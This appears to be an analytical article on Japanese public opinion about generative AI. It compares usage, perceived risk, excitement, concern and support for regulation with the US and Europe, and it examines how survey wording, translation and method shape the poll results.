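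The survey also asked about false information online, whether or not AI had produced it. Nearly half of respondents had believed something and later realised it was false, as had nearly 80% of those in their twenties and younger. About half of those in their thirties and younger thought political news on social media was reliable, compared with 30% overall. Young people may be easier to fool, but they probably also see more false information and may be better at recognising it afterwards.

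### How many people use generative AI?

The communications ministry asks people every year whether they have ever used a generative AI service at work or in daily life. Its annual white paper, *令和8年版 情報通信白書* (2026), puts the share who have at 9.1% for fiscal 2023, 26.7% for fiscal 2024 and 58.8% for fiscal 2025, which ended in March 2026.

Some of the latest rise comes from a change in the sample. The first two surveys covered people aged 20 and over, but the third added those aged 15 to 19, of whom 91.7% had used generative AI. Among people aged 20 and over, the rate was 52.2%, still almost double the previous year's rate.

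Other surveys found much lower usage rates. In Nomura's August 2024 survey, 9% of respondents had used generative AI. Jiji Press' *1 in 4 Believes AI Could Replace Friends, Family* (2026) reports a usage rate of 30.8% from interviews that began on 12 June 2026. Jiji approached 2,000 people aged 18 or over, and 57.1% gave valid answers.

| Age | Ministry, fiscal 2025: use or have used | Jiji, June 2026: use |
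|---|---|---|
| 15–19 | 91.7% | – |
| 20–29 (Jiji: 18–29) | 78.2% | 53.3% |
| 30–39 | 56.3% | 56.2% |
| 40–49 | 49.0% | 47.4% |
| 50–59 | 44.2% | 27.4% |
| 60–69 | 33.5% | 21.9% |
| All respondents | 58.8% | 30.8% |

Age explains most of the 28-point gap between the two totals. The ministry's survey stops at 69, whereas Jiji's has no upper limit. The ministry's total is also exactly the average of its six age groups, so the 15-to-19 group counts as much as each ten-year group. If we average Jiji's five groups under 70 in the same way, its usage rate rises to 41.2%. The comparable ministry figure, for people aged 20 to 69, is 52.2%, which leaves a gap of 11 points.

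The definition of use could account for much of the remaining gap. Jiji reported the share who "use" generative AI, and someone who tried ChatGPT once in 2023 would probably say no. About one in six of the ministry's users aged 20 and over had used it less than once a month or not at all in the past year. Excluding them lowers the ministry's figure from 52.2% to about 44%, 3 points above Jiji's adjusted figure. This assumes that all of these occasional users would have said no to Jiji, which is unlikely.

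The way the ministry found its respondents probably matters too. Equal age groups are typical of an online panel, whose members are already comfortable with technology. An online survey also misses people who do not use the internet, whom Jiji's interviewers could reach. Kobayashi and Murata put their share at 15%. Jiji also asked later, when use had probably risen further, so the method may have had a larger effect than the remaining gap suggests.

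The comparison with Nomura is better evidence of a mode effect. Both Nomura and the ministry counted people who had ever used generative AI, but Nomura left questionnaires at people's homes. Nomura found 9%, about a third of the ministry's 26.7% for fiscal 2024. Age cannot explain the gap, because even among people in their twenties Nomura found only 21%, less than the ministry's average for all ages. The ministry may have asked some months later, but growth in those months is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

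Japan had passed the government plan's 50% target by March 2026 on the ministry's measure, but was still well short of it in June on Jiji's. Either way, the Act can't explain all of the increase, since use had nearly tripled in the year before it and the first basic plan was still a draft in December 2025.

The white paper also suggests that lack of need or know-how may keep more people from using AI than fear does. Among those who had not used text-generating AI, 42.4% said they did not need it and 38.8% did not know how to use it, while only 10.4% cited concerns about leaks, security or safety.

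### More use, more perceived risk

As use grew, more people saw risks in AI. The ministry asked about dangers such as crime, leaks and biased content, and the share of people who saw a risk rose for every danger it had also asked about the year before. The most common concern was mistaking a realistic fake video, voice or image for the real thing, which 74.9% considered a risk.

Much of this increase came from people who previously had no opinion. "Don't know" answers fell from 20–22% for each risk in fiscal 2024 to 10–13% in fiscal 2025. Averaged over all the risks, the share who saw a risk rose from about 61% to 69%, but among people who gave an opinion it rose only from about 77% to 78%. Adding teenagers to the survey may also have affected the results. The survey therefore provides little evidence that using AI made people more afraid of it.

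### The Yomiuri's autumn polls of 2025 and 2026

The Yomiuri ran a mail survey on the media from 25 August to 30 September 2025, as the Act was taking full effect. According to Asia News Network's *Over 90% of Japanese concerned about misinformation, disinformation on social media* (2025), the newspaper contacted 3,000 voters and 2,039 (68%) gave valid answers. Of these respondents, 91% were concerned that false information on social media could influence election results, and 7% were not. The margin of error is about 1.2 points.

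The result cannot show how much of the worry is due to generative AI, because the question was not specifically about AI. A misleading clip of a candidate's speech can be made with ordinary editing software, and 91% were also concerned about such clips.

In another question, the Yomiuri told respondents that companies train generative AI on news articles and other copyrighted works without permission. 83% wanted stronger rules for AI service providers and 15% did not. The wording differed from that of the Yomiuri's two earlier copyright questions, but about eight in ten respondents wanted tighter rules both before and after the Act, which did not change copyright law.

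A year later the Yomiuri reported another 91%, this time for the share who feared manipulation by false information made with AI, according to *91 Prozent der Menschen in Japan fürchten Manipulation durch KI‑generierte Falschinformationen* (Ziegler, 2026). In the Yomiuri's 2024 mail survey, 86% feared that such information could manipulate public opinion, though the two figures may not be directly comparable.

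The 5-point difference is probably not due to chance alone, since its margin of error would be only 2 points if both polls were random samples with about 2,000 replies. The wording is a bigger problem, because the 2024 question also mentioned that false information had become easier to create and asked specifically about public opinion. The German summary of the 2026 result doesn't include the exact question, method or sample size, or make clear whether people feared being manipulated themselves or feared that others would be. The two figures show that this fear was very common in both years, but not that it had grown.

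## Japanese opinion compared with the United States and Europe

Question wording already affects poll results within Japan, and polls from different countries also differ in language, method and date. Surveys that ask the same question in several countries avoid some of these problems, although translation can still change the question's meaning.

### Excitement, nervousness and expected benefits

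The market research company Ipsos surveys people in around 30 countries about AI every year. For its 2023 report, published in Japanese as *A.I.に対する世界の見方 2023*, Ipsos surveyed 22,816 people under 75 between 26 May and 9 June 2023, online everywhere except India. The 2024 edition had about 1,000 respondents in Japan, according to the Sasakawa Peace Foundation's March 2026 article *AI Pessimism in Japan*.

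| Ipsos, 2023 | Japan | US | Germany | France | Britain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI products and services make me excited | 51% | 36% | 43% | 36% | 42% |
| AI products and services make me nervous | 23% | 63% | 46% | 52% | 65% |
| They have more benefits than drawbacks | 52% | 37% | 42% | 37% | 46% |
| In 3–5 years, AI will improve the time I need to get things done | 33% | 46% | 37% | 45% | 46% |
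| AI will improve my health | 16% | 32% | 25% | 37% | 33% |
| AI will improve my job (workers only) | 19% | 28% | 23% | 26% | 32% |
| AI will improve the job market | 22% | 21% | 20% | 21% | 21% |
| AI is likely to replace my current job within five years (workers only) | 33% | 28% | 19% | 29% | 28% |

Japanese respondents were more excited and far less nervous about AI than respondents in the other four countries. But they expected less personal benefit from it, and Japan had the lowest figures of all 31 countries on saving time, health and their own jobs.

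The 23% figure for nervousness may understate worry about AI in Japan. Ipsos' Japanese report translates "nervous" as *iraira*, which normally means "irritated". If respondents saw the same word, many who were worried about AI could have disagreed with the statement. Japan was 15 points below the next lowest country, Poland, which also suggests a translation problem. In its summary of the 2024 survey, Ipsos used *fuan* ("anxious") instead.

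In the 2026 edition, 47% of Japanese respondents were excited and 31% anxious, according to PR Times' *45% of Japanese Respondents Say AI Has Significantly Changed Their Daily Lives* (2026). Because the translation changed, the rise from 23% to 31% is not good evidence of growing anxiety. The fall in excitement from 51% to 47% is small enough to be chance, even if we treat the online samples as random. The share who said AI had changed their daily lives rose from 36% in 2023 to 45%.

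Answers to poll questions about AI and jobs depend heavily on whose job the question is about. In 2023, only 28% of American workers thought AI was likely to replace their own job within five years. In a May 2026 survey of 2,064 US adults by CBS News and the polling company YouGov, 65% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs in the country (CBS News, 2026). Americans may have become more pessimistic in those three years, but people can also expect job losses without expecting to lose their own job.

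### Concern in Pew's 2025 survey

In 2025, the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, asked a more balanced question in 25 countries. It asked whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence in daily life" made people more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or both equally (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, *How People Around the World View AI*, 2025).

| Pew, 2025 | More concerned | Equally both | More excited |
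|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 28% | 55% | 16% |
| United States | 50% | 38% | 10% |
| Germany | 29% | 53% | 17% |
| France | 35% | 49% | 15% |
| Britain | 39% | 46% | 13% |

Pew interviewed people in Japan and the three European countries by telephone between January and April. In June it surveyed 5,023 US adults online or by telephone. They belonged to a panel that Pew recruits by randomly sampling home addresses, whereas most online panels consist of volunteers.

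Pew's survey found that people in Japan are less worried about AI than Americans, by a gap of 22 points, which is too large to be due to chance. The difference in survey method may explain part of the gap, since the Cabinet Office's experiment found that Japanese people described their lives more positively to an interviewer than on a form. The comparison with Europe is less affected by method because Pew used the telephone in both Japan and Europe.

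People in Japan and Germany gave almost identical answers to Pew, although the share who told Ipsos in 2023 that AI made them nervous was 23 points lower in Japan than in Germany. This strengthens the suspicion that Ipsos' translation lowered the Japanese figure. Japan's lead in excitement also disappears in Pew's survey, perhaps because many people who told Ipsos that AI excited them were also concerned about it.

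Older people account for most of the concern in Japan. Poushter and colleagues found that 38% of those aged 50 and over were mainly concerned, compared with 16% of those aged 35 to 49 and 14% of adults under 35. In the US, the share varied less by age, from 47% to 54%.

### Use and perceived risk

In the communications ministry's survey for fiscal 2025, 75.6% of respondents in the US and the same share in Germany had used generative AI, compared with 58.8% in Japan, according to the ministry's white paper. The gap between Japan and the US was 17 points, down from 42 the year before.

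| Have used generative AI | Japan | US | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15–19 | 91.7% | 81.7% | 98.1% |
| 20–29 | 78.2% | 91.3% | 94.2% |
| 30–39 | 56.3% | 87.5% | 88.5% |
| 40–49 | 49.0% | 79.8% | 74.0% |
| 50–59 | 44.2% | 62.5% | 53.8% |
| 60–69 | 33.5% | 51.0% | 45.2% |

Japanese teenagers were 10 points ahead of American teenagers and about 6 points behind German ones, while Japanese people in their thirties and forties were 25 to 32 points behind their peers in both countries. However, the age groups were small. The percentages are all consistent with groups of 206 people in Japan and 104 each in the US and Germany, and the margin of error for 104 people is almost 10 points. As in Japan, the totals for the US and Germany are unweighted averages of the six age groups.

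Among people who had not used text-generating AI, not knowing how to use it was a more common obstacle in Japan (38.8%) than in the US (18.5%) or Germany (16.5%). Worries about leaks, security and safety were less common among non-users in Japan (10.4%) than in the US (19.9%) or Germany (16.0%).

When the ministry asked about specific dangers, though, people in Japan saw more risk than people in the US or Germany. In Japan, 74.9% considered it a risk that they would mistake a realistic fake for the real thing, compared with 68–69% in the other two countries. Averaged over all 11 dangers, the share who saw a risk was 69% in Japan, about 61% in the US and 59% in Germany. So Japanese respondents were less likely than Americans to say that AI worried them, but more likely to call a particular danger a risk. The ministry and Pew used different samples, which may explain some of this difference.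 But someone can also consider fake videos a serious risk without feeling nervous about AI in daily life.

### Why is Japan not more enthusiastic?

The Sasakawa Peace Foundation article calls Ipsos' 2024 results strikingly pessimistic. It notes that Japan resembles several Western countries and differs mainly from the rest of Asia. The 2023 figures fit this description, since 76% of respondents in South Korea were excited about AI, compared with 51% in Japan. The article offers three possible explanations.

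People with a bleak economic outlook may see new technology as a threat. The article cites a study of Sweden and Japan in which people who feared that AI would take their jobs viewed it more negatively, and surveys in which Japanese people were gloomier about the economy than other Asians. Ipsos' *Conflicting Global Perceptions around AI present Mixed Signals for Brands* (2025) also finds that excitement about AI seems tied to the economic outlook across countries. But South Korea is an exception. In 2023 only 17% there thought AI would improve the job market, the lowest share in any country surveyed, yet South Koreans were among the most excited about AI. Japan's share was 22%, about the same as in the US and the three European countries, so pessimism about the job market can't explain why Japanese respondents expected less personal benefit from AI than people in those countries did.

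**Low trust in institutions.** The government and large companies are promoting AI, and surveys by the communications firm Edelman find that trust in both is low in Japan. The article also cites the national ID card, whose adoption suffered because people distrusted the government. Pew's survey is a more direct test because Pew asked people how much they trusted their own country "to regulate the use of artificial intelligence effectively".

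| Trust own country to regulate AI | A lot or some | Not much or none | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 41% | 39% | 21% |
| United States | 44% | 47% | 9% |
| Germany | 70% | 20% | 10% |
| France | 47% | 45% | 8% |
| Britain | 57% | 30% | 13% |

Trust in the country to regulate AI was lowest in Japan, but active distrust was higher in the US and France. Within Japan, 52% of those mainly excited about AI trusted the country to regulate it, compared with 32% of those mainly concerned. This fits the explanation that low trust in regulation makes people more concerned about AI, though enthusiasm for AI could equally make people more trusting. However, Germans trusted their country far more than the Japanese did and were just as concerned about AI, which counts against the explanation.

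Low use of AI may contribute to pessimism in Japan, because people who have never tried a technology may find it less useful or more risky. The article cites an OECD survey in which around 19% of employees in Japan used AI at work, compared with 30–55% in the other countries with comparable data. It acknowledges that pessimism could also cause low use. The trend since then is evidence against low use as the main cause. The share of people in Japan who had used generative AI more than doubled in fiscal 2025 on the ministry's measure, but excitement was no higher in Ipsos' 2026 survey than in 2023. Americans also use AI more than the Japanese do, but are much more concerned about it.

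A fourth possibility, which the article does not discuss, is that Japanese respondents avoid firm answers. Several results point that way:

- 55% told Pew they were equally excited and concerned, the second-highest share in 25 countries after South Korea.
- 21% were unsure if they trusted Japan to regulate AI, about twice the share in the US or Germany.
- Japan had some of the lowest rates of agreement across eight statements about AI, hopeful and worried ones alike, in a chart of 2025 survey results in Stanford HAI's *Public Opinion* (2026).
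- Only 43% told Ipsos in 2023 that they understood AI well, the lowest share in any country. Yet in Pew's survey Japan had the highest share who had heard or read a lot about AI (53%).

Reluctance to agree with survey statements would lower the percentages for both excitement and nervousness. In the 2023 Ipsos survey, the two percentages add up to 74 in Japan, 88 in France, 89 in Germany, 99 in the US and 107 in Britain. But reluctance to agree can't fully explain Japan's low total, because Japanese respondents were more likely than those in the other four countries to agree that AI would change their daily lives in the next few years (65%) and that it had more benefits than drawbacks. In the ministry's survey, "don't know" answers about risks were no more common in Japan (10–13%) than in the US (11–14%), though slightly more common than in Germany (8–10%).

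The habit of choosing cautious answers probably explains part of Japan's low figures for personal benefits, where people could say that things would stay the same. It explains the gap with other Asian countries less well, since South Koreans chose Pew's middle option even more often than Japanese respondents did and were still far more excited in the Ipsos survey. A better test would offer a middle option to only half of the sample in each country.

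### Support for regulation

American polls also find majorities for more control of AI. The *AI Polling Memo* (2026) from Public Citizen, which campaigns for stricter rules, collects several. In a YouGov poll from September 2024, 72% of Americans wanted more regulation of the AI industry, up 15 points from an implied 57% in February 2023. The memo also cites a Gallup survey from September 2025 whose wording, like that of the Japan Press Research Institute's survey, included a drawback of regulation.

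Two polls from 2026 asked Americans to judge what the government had done so far. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Topline* (2026) gives results for 1,330 people surveyed in February and March. Song's *Are You Worried Too?* (2026) reports on a September survey of 1,206 adults by CNN and the research company SSRS.

The table sets these beside Japanese polls from similar dates, with each question in summary.

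| Date | Country and poll | What the pollster asked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | US, YouGov | More regulation of the AI industry | 57% in favour |
| April 2023 | Japan, Kyodo | Stricter regulation of AI development | 69.4% in favour |
| July–August 2024 | Japan, Japan Press Research Institute | Stronger regulation to remove harms such as fake news, even if Japan falls behind in AI | 59.7% leaned this way |
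| September 2024 | US, YouGov | More regulation of the AI industry | 72% in favour |
| August–September 2025 | Japan, Yomiuri | Stronger rules for AI service providers, after a statement about training on copyrighted works | 83% in favour |
| September 2025 | US, Gallup | Government should maintain rules for AI safety and data security, even if AI develops more slowly | 80% agreed |
| February–March 2026 | US, Annenberg | Has the government done too little, too much or about the right amount to regulate AI? | 65% too little |
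| September 2026 | US, CNN/SSRS | Is the federal government doing enough to oversee the development of AI? | 71% not enough |

The Gallup and press institute surveys both mentioned a drawback of regulation, but their questions were not equivalent. Americans could agree with the Gallup position by supporting rules they thought already existed, whereas the Japanese question was about stronger rules. The drawback in the Japanese question, falling behind other countries, may also sound worse than the one in Gallup's, developing AI more slowly. The 20-point difference therefore doesn't show that Americans are more willing to give up progress for safety.

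When a poll asks whether the government has done enough, people's answers also reflect their opinion of the government. In the CNN poll, taken when a Republican was president, 85% of Democrats, 67% of independents and 63% of Republicans thought the government was not doing enough. The Japanese polls asked about a policy instead.

Americans want more oversight of AI, but CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports from a September poll that they wanted to slow its development, not stop it. Most nevertheless worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people.

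Pew's European figures measure trust in regulators, not demand for new rules. Germans who trust their country to regulate AI may still want stricter laws, or may trust it because they think the existing laws are strict enough. KPMG's 17-country study is more useful here because it measured demand for regulation, and it placed Japan in the middle of the range.

### Kyodo and YouGov, early 2023

Kyodo's 69.4% and YouGov's 57% are only about two months apart, and at first sight they suggest that people in Japan were keener on regulation. If YouGov had 1,000 respondents and both samples were random, the margin of error on the 12-point difference would be about 4 points. Chance alone would not explain it, but several other things could:

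1. **The subject.** YouGov asked about an industry. Kyodo's question was about AI development or, in Eigo-Net's version, about chatbots.
2. **The date.** OpenAI released GPT-4, a much more capable model, in March 2023, between the two polls. Some Americans may have changed their minds by late April.
3. **The method.** Kyodo polled by telephone, while YouGov uses an online panel. People may be readier to choose "not sure" on a screen than to volunteer it to an interviewer.
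4. **The undecided.** Suppose 20% of YouGov's respondents were unsure but only 5% of Kyodo's were. Among those with an opinion, support would be 71% in the US and 73% in Japan, and the gap would almost vanish. These shares are invented, but they show how much depends on the missing figures.

The two polls are good evidence that most people in both countries favoured tighter regulation in early 2023, when few had used generative AI. They can't show which public wanted it more. Comparing Kyodo's result with YouGov's 2024 figure of 72% would reverse the order of the two countries. YouGov's two results are better evidence of change within the US, if it kept the wording the same.

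### Do anxious people want more rules?

In the United States, people with more negative views of AI were more likely to think the government had done too little to regulate it. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center poll, even among people who were very positive about AI, 43% held this view, compared with 57% of those with evenly mixed views and 83% of those who were very negative. The very positive group had only 84 people, but the 40-point gap between it and the very negative group is far larger than the margin of error.

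The link between concern about AI and support for regulation is much weaker across countries. People in Japan are far less concerned about AI than Americans, but most of them also want more regulation.

Age groups within Japan also show no simple link between concern about AI and support for government action. In the Yomiuri's poll of November 2023, people aged 40 to 59 were the most likely to want government measures against fake videos, at 81%. But in Pew's survey, people aged 35 to 49 were only slightly more concerned about AI than the youngest adults, while those aged 50 and over were much more concerned. The surveys used different age bands and dates, so this comparison is suggestive at best.

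The ministry's risk figures explain the Japanese results better. Most people in Japan see fake videos, crime and leaks as dangers, and most of the Japanese poll questions about regulation mentioned a harm of this kind. People can want rules against such harms without being anxious about AI as a whole.
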